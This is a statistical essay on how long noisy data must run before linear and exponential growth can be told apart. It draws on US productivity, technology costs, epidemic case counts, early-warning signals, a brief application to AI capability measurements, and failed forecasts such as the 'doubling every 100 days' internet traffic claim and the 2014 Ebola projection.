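The 2022 paper compares forecast errors. Critics replied that readers can't work out from average errors how far to change their minds. For that they need the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observed data under one model divided by its probability under the other. A reader who starts out thinking the models equally plausible and sees a ratio of 50 should end up 98% confident in the favoured one.

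For US TFP since 1954, the ratio is about 50 in favour of linear growth if each model has noise of a single fixed size. But the year-to-year swings in growth rates became smaller over this period, which Philippon counts as a success for his model. From 1890 to 2019, the typical unexpected change in the growth rate averaged 2.5 percentage points and shrank by about 0.036 points a year, while the typical unexpected change in the level of TFP showed no significant trend. This pattern follows from a linear model with noise of constant size, but not from an exponential model with proportional noise.

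This mismatch can account for the whole ratio. Suppose shocks have a constant absolute size while TFP rises along Philippon's line from 1.17 in 1954 to 2.76 in 2019. A model that wrongly assumes shocks of constant percentage size then loses by a factor of about 50 over 65 annual readings, even if its trend is exactly right. When the noise in both models can change over time, the ratio for the actual data drops to about 1.6, which would move a reader from 50% confidence to 61%.

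Longer records seem to favour exponential growth. For Britain before 1890, Philippon used GDP per head raised to the power of two thirds as a stand-in for TFP. He modelled the long run as straight lines with breaks around 1650, 1830 and 1930. With separate noise in each period, this model has eleven fitted parameters, so it will fit better than a plain exponential curve, which has two. An exponential model with the same three breaks fits the British data better than the linear one, by a likelihood factor in the thousands. A factor that large is more likely to reflect a flaw in the fitting than the strength of the evidence, but the result does not support linear growth.

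Philippon's own account of long-run growth is also partly exponential. He proposes that TFP grows linearly within a technological era, and that each year has about a 0.5% to 1% chance of starting a new era. The new yearly gain is proportional to the level of TFP when the era begins. After the three breaks, the yearly gains started at 0.35%, 0.82% and 3.3% of the TFP level. A series of straight lines, each steeper than the last, curves upward over the centuries, but three breaks are too few to tell whether the curve is exponential.

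Philippon (2023), in a revised draft of *Additive Growth*, tested whether luck could explain the post-war result. He simulated 5,000 histories of 73 years in which growth was exponential, with an average rate of 1.36% and yearly shocks of 1.22%. The linear model forecast better in a quarter of them, but its advantage matched the one in the actual data in only about 2%. That share was 4% among simulated histories with a slowdown. The formula behind the 74-year wait gives a similar result. For growth that starts at 2.45% and has shocks of this size, 73 years of data provide a statistical power of about 84%, so the post-war record is just long enough to reject a constant growth rate.

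The simulation partly answers the objection, because comparing forecast errors does not reward a model for describing the noise well. But it tests the linear model against only one alternative, exponential growth at a constant rate. If the growth rate fell once, for example in the 1970s, TFP would have grown exponentially both before and after the fall, and the linear model could still have forecast better.

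### Predictive scores from 1890 to 2022

Jones and colleagues, including Philippon, have since given a fuller answer. Both their models are random walks with drift, which is the yearly gain *b* in the linear model and the growth rate *g* in the exponential one, and in both the drift can change over time. For each year from 1890, each model produces a probability distribution for US TFP ten years later. The log predictive score is the logarithm of the probability density that a model assigned to the actual value. Jones and colleagues add up the scores for each model and call the difference between the two totals the log Bayes factor. They start with a 90% probability on exponential growth.

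The data were inconclusive until about 1960. Growth before the First World War was slow, so the two models' forecasts hardly differed. The trend then broke, and the estimated yearly gain rose from about 0.02 before the 1930s to about 0.07 by 1950, with TFP set to 1 in 1890. Neither model could predict this rise, and both forecasts for the 1950s were too low. An upward break also resembles the upward bend of an exponential curve, so it made the models hard to tell apart for decades. The economist Robert Solow, whose work made exponential TFP the standard assumption, had data for 1909–1949. When Jones and colleagues use only those years, the models' probabilities barely change from their starting values.

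From the late 1960s, the upward curve expected under exponential growth was noticeably absent. The probability of the linear model rose from the 1970s on, dipped briefly in the 2000s after the 1995 upswing in productivity, and was close to one by 2022.

The objection about noise applies to the main version of this test. The linear model has yearly shocks of 0.069, which is 7% of TFP in 1890 but less than 1% of today's level of about 8. The exponential model has shocks of 3.2% throughout, so its recent forecasts are very wide, which is enough to make them score badly. Jones and colleagues address this with two further tests. One lets the size of the shocks change three times in each model, and the probability of linear growth still ends near one. The other compares only the central forecasts, whose mean squared error over ten years is 0.068 for the linear model and 0.158 for the exponential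 one.

The first of these tests is the better answer, because the second measures errors in units of TFP. A 5% miss at today's level therefore counts as much as a 25% miss when TFP was 1.6, and recent decades dominate the result. But the linear model also has smaller percentage errors for the post-war years. Philippon reports typical ten-year errors of 4.5% for the linear model and 5.9% for the exponential one.

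Jones and colleagues also allow for breaks in the growth rate, which the earlier simulation had left out. The linear model performs better even when it is allowed only one change in its yearly gain and the exponential model is allowed two changes in its rate. The exponential model follows the data only with both changes, a rise around the 1940s and a fall around the 1960s. Under the linear model, there is clear evidence of only one change, in the 1930s.

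The final probability is likely too extreme. A true Bayes factor combines forecasts one step ahead, each made after seeing the previous outcome. Here, a new ten-year forecast starts every year, so neighbouring forecasts share nine years of shocks, and adding up their scores counts the same evidence several times. Jones and colleagues reduce every score to a quarter of its value, partly because a lead of 3 log points, or 20 to 1, "can easily happen with noisy data". Because each forecast covers ten years, a tenth might be more suitable. A lead of 30 log points would raise the linear model's probability from 10% to 99.5% with a weight of a quarter, but only to 69% with a weight of a tenth.

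The international evidence resembles that in the 2022 paper but is less uniform. Jones and colleagues find that the linear model forecasts better in 22 of the 23 countries over 1950–2022. They name Ireland as the exception in the text, but in their table of forecast errors it is Greece. Korea and Taiwan, which grew very fast, also look close to linear. The result for China is ambiguous because its trend broke around 1980, much as the American trend did in the 1930s.

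These tests answer the objection for the period since the 1930s. US productivity has not grown by a constant percentage over those ninety years, and changing noise doesn't explain why the exponential model fails. The tests don't show that growth is exactly linear, and Jones and colleagues say they could not reject models with a weaker bend. The tests also don't cover the British record, because their data start in 1890. In a later, 2026 version, Jones and colleagues call US growth "conditionally additive", a narrower description that fits a yearly gain that is steady for long periods and occasionally changes.

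### Technology costs as random walks

Productivity is a single series with one major break, so we can learn little from it about how often trends change. Farmer and Lafond studied 53 technologies whose costs were falling, from transistors and DNA sequencing to beer and polystyrene, and modeled the logarithm of each cost as a random walk with drift. For each past date, they estimated the drift from the previous five yearly changes and forecast costs up to 20 years ahead. They then compared the resulting 6,391 forecasts with the actual costs.

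If the yearly shocks are independent with standard deviation *K*, and the analyst estimates the drift from *m* past changes, the expected squared error of a forecast τ years ahead is

*K*² × (τ + τ²/*m*)

The first term comes from future shocks, so more past data cannot reduce it. The second comes from the error in the estimated drift, and it exceeds the first once the forecast horizon is longer than the data record. With 20 years of data, the typical error is 3.9*K* at ten years and 6.3*K* at twenty. If the noise were scatter around a fixed line, the errors would be only about 1.3 and 1.5 times the size of the scatter. An analyst who wrongly assumes a fixed line will therefore publish forecast ranges that are far too narrow, and will mistake ordinary movement away from the line for a change in trend.

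Actual squared errors grew with τ much as the formula predicts but were about twice as large. Farmer and Lafond could match them by assuming that 63% of each year's shock carries over into the next year's change, which gives changes in consecutive years a correlation of about 0.45. The 63% figure is uncertain. Their estimates from the individual series averaged only 25%, though such short series give poor estimates.

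Farmer and Lafond forecast solar panel prices from a record of 33 yearly changes, in which prices fell by about 10% a year with yearly shocks of 15%. If the shocks were independent, the chance that panels would cost more in 2030 than in 2013 would be about 1%. With the carry-over of 63%, the chance is 5%, the figure they give.

They also found that technologies which improve faster are noisier. On average, *K* is about 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement (both in logarithms). Fast growth therefore shortens the wait for an answer by less than it would if the noise stayed the same. The formula for a random walk gives the time needed to detect a doubling of the pace, assuming that the analyst knows the old pace exactly and that the shocks keep their old size:

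| Yearly rate of improvement | Typical yearly shock | Wait, independent shocks | Wait, 63% carry-over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3.5% | 24 years | 46 years |
| 10% | 9.6% | 7 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 40% | 5 years | 10 years |

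## Estimating growth from early counts: methods from epidemics

Productivity and technology costs are measured about once a year, so identifying their trends takes years or decades. In an outbreak, health authorities count cases every day, and the number can double within a week, so epidemiologists can estimate the growth rate much sooner. Because governments act on these estimates within days, epidemiologists have also studied in detail how the estimates go wrong.

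### A growth rate from daily counts

Suppose the expected number of new cases changes by a factor of e^*r* each day, where *r* is the growth rate. If people fall ill independently, the actual counts follow a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. On a day with 10 expected cases, the count has a standard deviation of √10, or about 3. Poisson regression finds the starting level and the *r* that make the observed counts most probable. It works much like fitting a straight line on a logarithmic axis, with more weight on days with more cases.

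*Using influenza surveillance networks to estimate state-specific prevalence of SARS-CoV-2* applied this method to US deaths from COVID-19 between 5 March and 1 April 2020. The growth rate was 0.23 a day, or a doubling time of three days. The study left out 2–5 April because those days influenced the fitted slope unusually strongly, as readings at the end of a record often do.

With an average of *N* cases a day for *T* days, the standard error of the growth rate is about

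√(12/(*NT*³)).

Doubling the length of the record divides the uncertainty by 2.8, while doubling the number of cases a day divides it by only 1.4. At 10 cases a day, the 95% interval narrows as follows:

| Days of data | 95% interval around the estimated daily growth rate |
|---|---|
| 7 | ±11.6 percentage points |
| 14 | ±4.1 |
| 22 | ±2.1 |
| 28 | ±1.4 |

An analyst who wants an 80% chance of telling growth from no growth, with a 5% false-alarm rate, needs

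*T*³ ≈ 94.2/(*Nr*²).

This is the earlier formula for telling a faster pace from a jump, with σ² = 1/*N* because the scatter of a Poisson count is 1/√*N* of its mean. Gerrodette (1987) derived the general rule for wildlife surveys in *A Power Analysis for Detecting Trends*. For an average of 10 cases a day and growth of 3% a day, *T*³ is about 10,500 and the wait is 22 days, during which the daily count nearly doubles. If the count starts at 10 instead of averaging 10, the later days supply more cases and the wait falls to about 20 days.

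Real cases rarely arrive independently. One person may infect a dozen others at a gathering, and laboratories may report a week's results together. The variance of the counts is then φ times the mean, where φ is greater than 1. In *Unjustified Poisson assumptions lead to overconfident estimates of the effective reproductive number*, Němcová, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) point out that widely used software ignores φ, which makes its standard errors too small by a factor of √φ. They simulated outbreaks with φ equal to 1.5 and 6. For these values, the table gives the wait in the 3% example and, from their formula, how often a supposed 90% interval contains the true value.

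| Variance divided by mean, φ | Wait to detect 3% daily growth | True coverage of a "90%" interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (Poisson) | 22 days | 90% |
| 1.5 | 25 days | 82% |
| 6 | 40 days | 50% |

The remedy is to estimate the extra scatter from the data along with the growth rate. *Transmission potential of mpox in mainland China, June-July 2023* did this by replacing the Poisson distribution with the negative binomial, which has an additional parameter for the spread.

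### Between linear and exponential growth

Standard epidemic models assume that an outbreak starts out exponentially. Viboud, Simonsen and Chowell (2015), in *A generalized-growth model to characterize the early ascending phase*, let the data decide. Their model is

d*C*/d*t* = *rC*^*p*,

where *C* is the total number of cases so far and d*C*/d*t* is the number of new cases per day. The exponent *p* controls how strongly the existing total drives new cases:

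| *p* | Total cases | New cases per day |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Linear | Constant |
| 1/2 | Square of time | Linear |
| 2/3 | Cube of time | Square of time |
| 1 | Exponential | Exponential |

For any *p* below 1, the solution is

*C*(*t*) = [*C*(0)^(1−*p*) + (1 − *p*)*rt*]^(1/(1−*p*)),

so the total eventually grows as a power of time, and its percentage growth rate falls as the total rises. Linear and exponential growth are the two ends of one scale, and an analyst can estimate where on it an outbreak lies.

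Small departures of *p* from 1 change forecasts a great deal. Chowell and Viboud (2016), in *Is it growing exponentially fast?*, simulated outbreaks that began with one case and had *r* = 0.4 a day and *p* = 0.96. The formula gives about 217 cases after 15 days and 18,000 after 30. An exponential curve that starts at one case and matches the number of new cases on day 15 predicts about 39,000 for day 30, more than twice the true total. More data reduces random error but can't correct a model of the wrong shape. Chowell and Viboud found that the exponential estimate of *r* moved further from the true value as the record grew from three to five generations of infection (a generation is the time from one person's infection to the next person's).

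Viboud and colleagues fitted the model to 20 outbreaks. The average *p* was 0.61, with large differences between outbreaks:

| Outbreak | Readings | *p* | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influenza, San Francisco, 1918 | 19 days | 0.98 | 0.91–1.00 |
| Smallpox, Khulna (Bangladesh), 1972 | 9 weeks | 0.95 | 0.85–1.00 |
| Plague, Bombay, 1905–06 | 9 weeks | 0.86 | 0.68–1.00 |
| Ebola, Gueckedou (Guinea), 2014 | 11 weeks | 0.71 | 0.31–1.00 |
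| AIDS, New York City, from 1982 | 11 years | 0.57 | 0.57–0.58 |
| Measles, London, 1948 | 9 weeks | 0.51 | 0.47–0.55 |
| Foot-and-mouth disease, Uruguay, 2001 | 11 days | 0.42 | 0.27–0.58 |
| Ebola, Grand Bassa (Liberia), 2014 | 9 weeks | 0.42 | 0.09–0.83 |
| Ebola, Bomi (Liberia), 2014 | 8 weeks | 0.14 | 0.00–0.37 |

With ten or so weekly readings, the interval for *p* often covers much of the scale. The Gueckedou interval ranges from a total that grows as time to the power 1.4 to a true exponential. Even these intervals are probably too narrow, because Viboud and colleagues assumed Poisson scatter. This is clearest for New York, where the AIDS counts were so large that Poisson scatter is relatively tiny, but changes in how doctors defined and reported the disease could easily move *p* by more than 0.01.

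Two choices in the method push the estimates down. The data can include counts up to the peak of an outbreak, and growth slows before the peak whatever its early shape. Viboud and colleagues also capped *p* at 1, so their method could not have found growth faster than exponential.

Nine or nineteen readings can give some information about *p* because outbreaks grow so much during the record. San Francisco's influenza grew at about 0.3 a day for 19 days, so *gt* reached 5.7, enough for an exponential to grow 300-fold. In the 2% example, *gt* reaches only 0.2 after ten years.

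### Local Ebola outbreaks and the national totals

National case counts in the 2014 West African Ebola epidemic appeared to grow exponentially, and forecasters initially assumed that this would continue. In *The Western Africa Ebola Virus Disease Epidemic*, Chowell, Viboud and colleagues (2015) broke the counts down by district. They studied districts with at least 100 cases and followed each outbreak for at least three generations of infection, or about six weeks. On a logarithmic axis, the national totals had long straight stretches, but the district totals soon curved below a straight line. Linear or quadratic growth fitted the district totals better than exponential growth.

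A total that grows as the square of time takes longer and longer to double. At day 30 the next doubling takes 12 days, and at day 60 it takes 25.

Chowell and colleagues give two possible reasons for the slow local growth. The first is that Ebola spreads mainly through close contact, so a patient's contacts are often family members whom someone else has already infected. If people infect only their nearest neighbours on a map, the disease advances as a front, and the total grows as the square of time. The second is that people became more careful and control measures took hold. Chowell and colleagues favour the first reason for the early stage, because growth in Gueckedou was already slower than exponential during the three months before the World Health Organization (WHO) learned of the outbreak. The later estimate of *p* for Gueckedou weakens this argument, since its interval includes 1.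 Margibi, Bo and Bombali also had values of *p* close to 1, so slow growth was common but not universal among the districts.

The national curves rose faster than the local ones because the virus kept reaching new districts, on average one every 10 to 13 days in each country. If new districts join at a steady rate and each grows as the square of time, the national total grows as the cube of time. For the total to grow exponentially, the number of affected districts must also grow exponentially. But cubic and exponential growth are hard to tell apart in a short record. Between days 60 and 160, a cubic curve is never more than about 25% away from its best-fitting exponential, a gap that is easy to miss on an axis covering several orders of magnitude.

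A good exponential fit to a total is weak evidence that the process behind it compounds. District figures could have settled the matter for Ebola, but according to *Perspectives on model forecasts of the 2014–2015 Ebola epidemic in West Africa*, they became public only in November 2014, when the main surge was already over. Chowell and colleagues advise against extending an exponential forecast for Ebola beyond two to four generations, or one to two months.

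### Why running totals give false precision

Chowell and colleagues fitted their curves to cumulative counts, as many Ebola modellers did in 2014. Cumulative counts are attractive because they are smooth, but they are smooth only because each total includes all the earlier counts, along with their errors. If a clinic reports five cases too many in the first week, every later total is five too high. Adding up the counts turns independent errors into a random walk, the kind of noise that makes productivity trends hard to measure.

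Running totals look smooth because each one includes all the earlier counts, along with their errors. Standard curve fitting treats the errors in the totals as independent, so it overstates the precision of the fit. For example, suppose a straight line is fitted to 39 weekly running totals, and the weekly counts have independent errors of equal size. The usual formula makes the standard error of the slope almost eight times too small, so a nominal 99% interval contains the true slope only about a quarter of the time.

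In *Avoidable errors in the modelling of outbreaks of emerging pathogens*, King, Domenech de Cellès and colleagues (2015) found the same failure in a realistic epidemic model. They simulated 500 outbreaks of 39 weeks at each of three levels of reporting noise, then fitted a smooth epidemic curve to the weekly counts and to the running totals. Both fits gave roughly the right transmission rate on average, but the 99% intervals from the running totals contained the true value only about 25% of the time.

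King and colleagues trace the overconfidence in forecasts to three causes:

- The fit ignores the correlation between successive errors.
- It underestimates the size of the reporting noise, because adding up the counts has smoothed the noise away.
- A smooth curve leaves out chance in the spread of the disease itself, so the forecast range widens too slowly with time.

Some Ebola estimates published in 2014 have suspiciously narrow intervals. *Transmission dynamics and control of Ebola virus disease (EVD)* fitted an exponential model to Liberia's cumulative cases and gave a growth rate of 0.053 a day, with a 95% interval of 0.051 to 0.055. That interval would determine the doubling time to within about half a day, even though the data were early reports from a health system in crisis.

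The finding that local growth was slower than exponential probably holds despite this criticism, since fitting running totals did not bias the average estimate in the simulations. But such fits overstate the certainty of their estimates. King and colleagues recommend fitting the raw counts with models that treat transmission itself as partly random.

King and colleagues also recommend simulating data from the fitted model and comparing the result with the real series. Their simulated epidemics for Guinea and Liberia varied more from week to week than the real ones, and the correlation between one week's count and the next was higher in the real data than in almost any simulation. This suggested that the model, which assumes that everyone mixes with everyone, was missing something. They suspected the shifting local hotspots.

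### Why a resurgence is harder to detect than a decline

During an outbreak, health authorities track the reproduction number *R*, the average number of people each case infects, to see when the outbreak changes direction. Cases rise when *R* is above 1 and fall when it is below 1. When growth is slower than exponential, *R* drifts down towards 1 as the outbreak goes on.

Parag and Donnelly (2022), in *Fundamental limits on inferring epidemic resurgence in real time*, asked how quickly anyone could detect a change in *R* if the authorities recorded every case perfectly. In their model, the number of new cases on a given day follows a Poisson distribution with mean *R*Λ, where Λ counts recent cases weighted by how infectious they are that day. The smallest possible standard error of *R* is then

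√(*R*/λ),

where λ is Λ added up over the days in the analysis.

Suppose *R* has risen to 1.2. At about 10 cases a day, a week of data gives λ = 70 and a standard error of 0.13. The rise above 1 is then only 1.5 standard errors, which chance could easily produce. At 1,000 cases a day, the same rise is 15 standard errors. Governments impose controls when cases are many, but resurgences usually begin when cases are few, so estimates of *R* are least precise when an early warning would be most useful.

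To measure the delay, Parag and Donnelly simulated 1,000 epidemics for each of five diseases. They compared the date when a real-time analysis detected the change with the date from an analysis of the full record. Detecting a resurgence took at least 5 to 10 times as long as detecting a decline, and the delay was about one generation of infection. Reporting delays add to this. The asymmetry comes from the number of cases, not the direction of change, so if *R* rises for most of the population when cases are already numerous, the rise is visible almost at once.

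Averaging over different groups makes growth harder still to detect. The overall *R* is the average of each group's *R*, weighted by its share of current infectiousness. Suppose a new variant with *R* = 1.5 accounts for a tenth of that infectiousness, while the rest has *R* = 0.9. The overall *R* is 0.96, and the epidemic seems to be shrinking. After a little more than one generation, the new variant's share is large enough to push the average above 1.

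*Risk averse reproduction numbers improve resurgence detection* proposes an alternative to this average and applies it to six COVID-19 datasets in which resurgences began locally before spreading. Parag and Donnelly expect new kinds of data, such as virus levels in wastewater, to help more than better analysis of case counts. They also argue that acting on weak evidence may be worth the false alarms, depending on the action's drawbacks.

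### Critical slowing down

Some researchers have tried to give a warning before *R* reaches 1. Their method relies on critical slowing down, the tendency of a system to recover more slowly from disturbances near a threshold. If a disease can't sustain itself locally but keeps arriving from abroad, an extra batch of cases halves with each generation when *R* is 0.5, but takes more than 13 generations to halve when *R* is 0.95. As *R* nears 1, disturbances accumulate, so the counts vary more and each one resembles the one before more closely.

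In a simple model with 10 imported cases per generation, the average number of cases is 10/(1 − *R*), the variance is that average divided by (1 − *R*²), and the correlation between one generation and the next is *R*.

| *R* | Average cases per generation | Standard deviation | Correlation with the previous generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20 | 5 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 50 | 12 | 0.8 |
| 0.95 | 200 | 45 | 0.95 |

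Rising variance and autocorrelation should be a sign that a threshold is near, but they don't indicate how large an outbreak will be or when it will come. *R* may also stop just short of 1, or cross it and fall back.

Tests of these signals on COVID-19 data had mixed results. In *Early warning signal reliability varies with COVID-19 waves*, O'Brien and Clements (2021) combined variance, autocorrelation and skewness (how lopsided the scatter is) in daily data from 24 countries. The combined signal could anticipate rises in cases, but its reliability differed from wave to wave. A systematic review, *The potential of resilience indicators to anticipate infectious disease outbreaks*, describes attempts to anticipate the first wave. One analysis had a false-negative rate of 62%. Another anticipated the outbreak in seven of nine countries, but that success is hard to judge without a false-positive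 rate, because a method that always predicted an outbreak would catch every one.

Dablander, Heesterbeek and colleagues (2022) report the clearest failure of early warning signals in *Overlapping timescales obscure early warning signals of the second COVID-19 wave*. They calculated ten indicators for 27 European countries before the second wave of 2020. In theory, nine of these should have risen. Across all countries and indicators, they found 22 significant rises and 61 significant falls. No country had more than three rising indicators, and eleven had none.

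The theory assumes the system settles and then drifts slowly towards the threshold. In Europe, *R* began climbing again before cases had finished falling from the first wave, and it typically took about six weeks to go from its lowest point to its next peak. The tail of the first wave dominated the data, and the variance in cases fell as cases did. In simulations, Dablander and colleagues found that the indicators worked well when *R* stayed at 0.5 for 200 days before rising, but most worked poorly when it stayed there for only 25 days. A fall in the indicators can't serve as the warning instead, because they also fall after a first wave when no second one follows.

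The significance test made detection even harder because it compared each trend with what a series with no trend would produce, even though a series just after a wave slopes downward anyway. In the realistic simulations, the test almost never detected the approaching wave. Dablander and colleagues suggest that estimating *R* and forecasting when it will pass 1 may be more reliable.

### Series with a few readings a year

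The formula for the uncertainty of a growth rate works for any regular series if the analyst replaces the Poisson scatter with that series' own scatter. Gerrodette applied it to aerial counts of California sea otters, in which a single count had a standard deviation of 13%. One flight a year for five years gives a 72% chance of detecting growth of 10% a year.

That figure applies when the size of the scatter is known. If the analyst has to estimate it from the same five counts, the power drops to about 42%. Critics objected that the method overstates power, and Gerrodette (1991) replied in *Models for Power of Detecting Trends* that their comments did not invalidate the original analysis.

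If the otters increase by 5% a year, surveying every third year instead of every year halves the number of surveys but lengthens the wait only from seven years to nine.

Correcting for extra scatter is harder with few readings. If an analyst fits a line to six points, the true variance is probably anywhere from about a third of the estimated variance to eight times it. Estimating the noise from a longer earlier record is safer, if the measurement has not changed.

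The generalized-growth model requires a quantity that has a natural zero and multiplies many times over the record. A capability index has no natural zero, so adding 100 points to every score would change the fitted *p* even though the AI models stayed the same. The time horizon has a natural zero and doubled roughly ten times between 2019 and 2025, which rules out linear growth in hours. It is still unclear whether *p* is above 1, and testing this requires removing the upper limit that Viboud and colleagues imposed on *p*.

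The warning about running totals applies to any series in which each value includes earlier ones, such as a moving average. The frontier record has a related problem, because a lucky high score stays on it until another model does better. Comparing the data with simulations from the fitted model works at any sampling rate, although with a short series it will reveal only large faults.

The low-count problem that Parag and Donnelly describe is partly reversed in AI. Relative noise falls as an outbreak grows and produces more cases, whereas AI measurements become less certain as progress continues, because models with longer time horizons are measured on the part of the test with the fewest tasks. The masking effect still applies, since an average over many developers can hide a faster pace at one of them.

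Critical slowing down is of no use for such series because the method needs dozens of readings taken while the system fluctuates around a steady level, and AI capabilities have no steady level. An autocorrelation of 0.5 estimated from one year of six readings has a standard error of about 0.35, which is too large to distinguish it from zero or from 0.95.

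## Past calls of growth that failed, in both directions

Forecasters rarely wait as long as the formulas require. Several well-known growth forecasts are now old enough to compare with what happened. Some were errors that the data already available, or one more year of it, would have revealed, while others were errors that nobody could have known about in time.

### Internet traffic "doubling every 100 days"

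In 1998, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *The Emerging Digital Economy* reported that Internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, or about 12.5-fold growth a year. It credited the figure to UUNET, one of the largest operators of Internet backbones, the long-distance links that connect local networks.

Internet traffic had roughly doubled every 100 days for two years. The early traffic figures are precise because the National Science Foundation funded the main US backbone until the end of 1994. *Growth of the Internet* (Coffman and Odlyzko, 2001) estimates the later ones. The last column of the table shows what traffic would have been if it had kept doubling every 100 days after the end of 1996.

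| December | US backbone traffic, terabytes a month | Doubling every 100 days from 1996 |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 1.0 | – |
| 1992 | 4.4 | – |
| 1994 | 16.3 | – |
| 1996 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| 1997 | 2,500–4,000 | 19,000 |
| 1998 | 5,000–8,000 | 240,000 |
| 1999 | 10,000–16,000 | 3 million |
| 2000 | 20,000–35,000 | 37 million |

Traffic doubled every year until 1994, then grew 92-fold in two years, doubling every 112 days on average. From 1997 it again doubled about once a year. The burst was therefore a one-time jump that left traffic 23 times higher than the old trend would have.

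Coffman and Odlyzko (1998), in *The size and growth rate of the Internet*, traced the Commerce Department's figure, a doubling of traffic every 100 days, to a report whose data ended in 1996. One more annual reading was enough to reject it. At that rate, traffic would have reached 19,000 terabytes a month at the end of 1997, nearly five times the highest estimate. The estimates were rough, but not rough enough to explain that gap. Coffman and Odlyzko had made theirs from public sources by early 1998.

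Simple multiplication would also have exposed the error. In *Internet growth*, Odlyzko calculated that doubling every three months from the end of 1994 to the end of 2000 would have multiplied traffic almost 17 million times. Even with a generous estimate of 500 million users, each user would have averaged about 1.5 million bits per second around the clock. Most users at the time had modems that carried at most 28,000 bits per second and were typically online for less than an hour a day.

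The industry's own statements were also inconsistent. In an early 1998 interview, John Sidgmore, who ran the Internet business of UUNET's parent company WorldCom, said that its Internet revenue was about doubling each year and that the bandwidth of UUNET's links was growing tenfold each year. For both to be true, prices would normally have to fall about fivefold a year, and Coffman and Odlyzko saw no such fall.

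In late 2000, James Crowe, the head of the network company Level 3, was still citing a doubling of traffic every three or four months as proof that the supply of optical fibre could not meet demand. The telecommunications crash began that year, when investors realised that the capacity built or under construction far exceeded the traffic.

Ten years later, Odlyzko asked network engineers what they had believed at the time. His *summary on Internet traffic growth myths* (2010) reports that those at large networks had known by the late 1990s that the claim was false. They kept quiet partly out of loyalty to colleagues and partly because the story helped them win budgets. Engineers at small providers had often seen very fast growth in their own traffic and assumed it was typical. Managers at AT&T's Internet business were telling customers that traffic grew tenfold a year. AT&T's own traffic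 was growing fourfold, so by their figures the company was losing market share. Its share was actually doubling every year.

Growth in capacity made the claim look more plausible. Traffic had slowed in 1997 partly because manufacturers could not supply enough equipment, and when the equipment arrived, capacity grew very fast. Many people assumed that traffic would fill any new link. When the British academic network JANET doubled its transatlantic capacity in May 1998, it reported brisk use of the new link in a press release, but daily traffic rose by less than a third. Traffic on the Swiss academic network's link to the United States grew at a steady 88% a year from 1996 to 2001, even though the network once tripled the link's capacity within a month.

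### The projection of 1.4 million Ebola cases

In September 2014, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published *Estimating the Future Number of Cases in the Ebola Epidemic*, by Meltzer, Atkins and colleagues. Using data up to late August, it found that total cases in Liberia and Sierra Leone were doubling about every 20 days. If this continued, the two countries would have about 550,000 cases by 20 January 2015, or 1.4 million after multiplying by 2.5 to allow for unreported cases. CDC's *2014 Ebola Outbreak in West Africa* (2016) gives a final count of 24,802 for the two countries and 28,616 with Guinea.

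The projection assumed no additional interventions and no changes in behaviour, such as safer burials. Meltzer and colleagues also modelled a scenario in which about 70% of patients were in treatment units or otherwise effectively isolated by late December. In that scenario, the epidemic would be almost over by the same January date. They added that the higher projections would become very unlikely once governments had delivered the help they had just promised.

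The projection was a planning tool. Meltzer, Santibanez and colleagues, in *Modeling in Real Time During the Ebola Response*, write that officials wanted to compare the epidemic with and without intervention. In the model, each month of delay roughly tripled the number of daily cases at the peak. By March 2015, ten countries had provided about $2.2 billion in aid. *Perspectives on model forecasts of the 2014–2015 Ebola epidemic in West Africa* concludes that the dire early estimates probably helped prompt this response. A low final count does not refute a forecast of what would happen without action if people then acted.

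Even so, a conditional forecast can be wrong about what would happen under its own condition. This one extended exponential growth for 145 days past the end of the data, or about seven doublings. Meltzer and colleagues had checked the model only against cases reported 11 to 16 days after the data ended, less than one doubling, and found errors under 9%. Small errors compound over a longer period. A doubling time of 22 days instead of 20 would have lowered the total by more than a third. Meltzer and colleagues suggested that it might be better to limit such projections to about three months.

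The two countries also turned out very differently. CDC's *Updating the Estimates of the Future Number of Cases* (2015) compares the original projections with the cases reported by 27 December 2014:

| Country | Projected | Reported | Projected ÷ reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberia | 226,000 | 8,012 | 28 |
| Sierra Leone | 7,600 | 9,409 | 0.8 |

The same model's projection was far too high for one country and slightly too low for the other. In Liberia, weekly cases peaked at about 600 in mid-September, before CDC published the projection on 26 September. Responses to the published figures therefore cannot explain the peak, although local people and earlier aid may already have changed the epidemic's course. Because the condition did not hold in either country, we cannot tell from the final counts how much of the error came from assuming exponential growth.

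Comparing the projected 1.4 million cases with the 28,616 reported exaggerates the miss, because only the projection includes an allowance for unreported cases. The projection also left out Guinea, which the reported total includes. Without the allowance or Guinea, the comparison is 550,000 projected cases with 24,802 reported, a ratio of 22. The allowance, a multiplier of 2.5, was also uncertain, and CDC later lowered it to 1.5 for Liberia and 2.0 for Sierra Leone.

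### The US productivity upswing after 1995

US output per hour worked grew about 1.5% a year from the early 1970s to the mid-1990s, about 3% a year from 1996 to 2004, and about 1.5% a year again over the next decade. Forecasters were slow to recognise the faster growth, and many then expected it to last.

In 1998, about three years into the upswing, economists still disagreed about it. The Commerce Department's publication that year quotes Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, as telling Congress that productivity had been growing faster in recent years. It mentions predictions of a 25-year "long boom", but also sceptics, who could point out that government data contained little direct evidence of gains outside the computer and communications industries.

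Edge, Laubach and Williams (2004), in *Learning and Shifts in Long-Run Productivity Growth*, studied how economists revised their long-run forecasts in the 1970s, when growth slowed, and in the 1990s, when it sped up. They argue that such shifts are difficult to distinguish in real time from passing fluctuations. A simple updating rule based on a Kalman filter describes the forecasts of both periods. Such a rule moves the forecast part of the way towards each new reading, and moves it less when the readings are noisier.

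Suppose that forecasters close a tenth of the gap between their forecast and actual growth each year (an assumed figure) and that growth rises from 1.5% to 3%. Their forecast reaches only 2.1% after five years and 2.4% after nine. If growth then falls back to 1.5%, the forecast is still 2.0% five years later. A cautious rule therefore gives forecasts that are too low during the upswing and too high after it. A faster rule would shorten both delays, but it would also react more to every good or bad year.

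The random-walk formula gives a similar delay. Assuming yearly shocks to growth of 1.3 percentage points, it takes about six years to detect a rise of 1.5 points with 80% power, even if the old pace is known exactly. An analyst could have been reasonably confident of the rise by the end of 2001, three years before the faster pace ended. Detecting that end would have taken about another six years.

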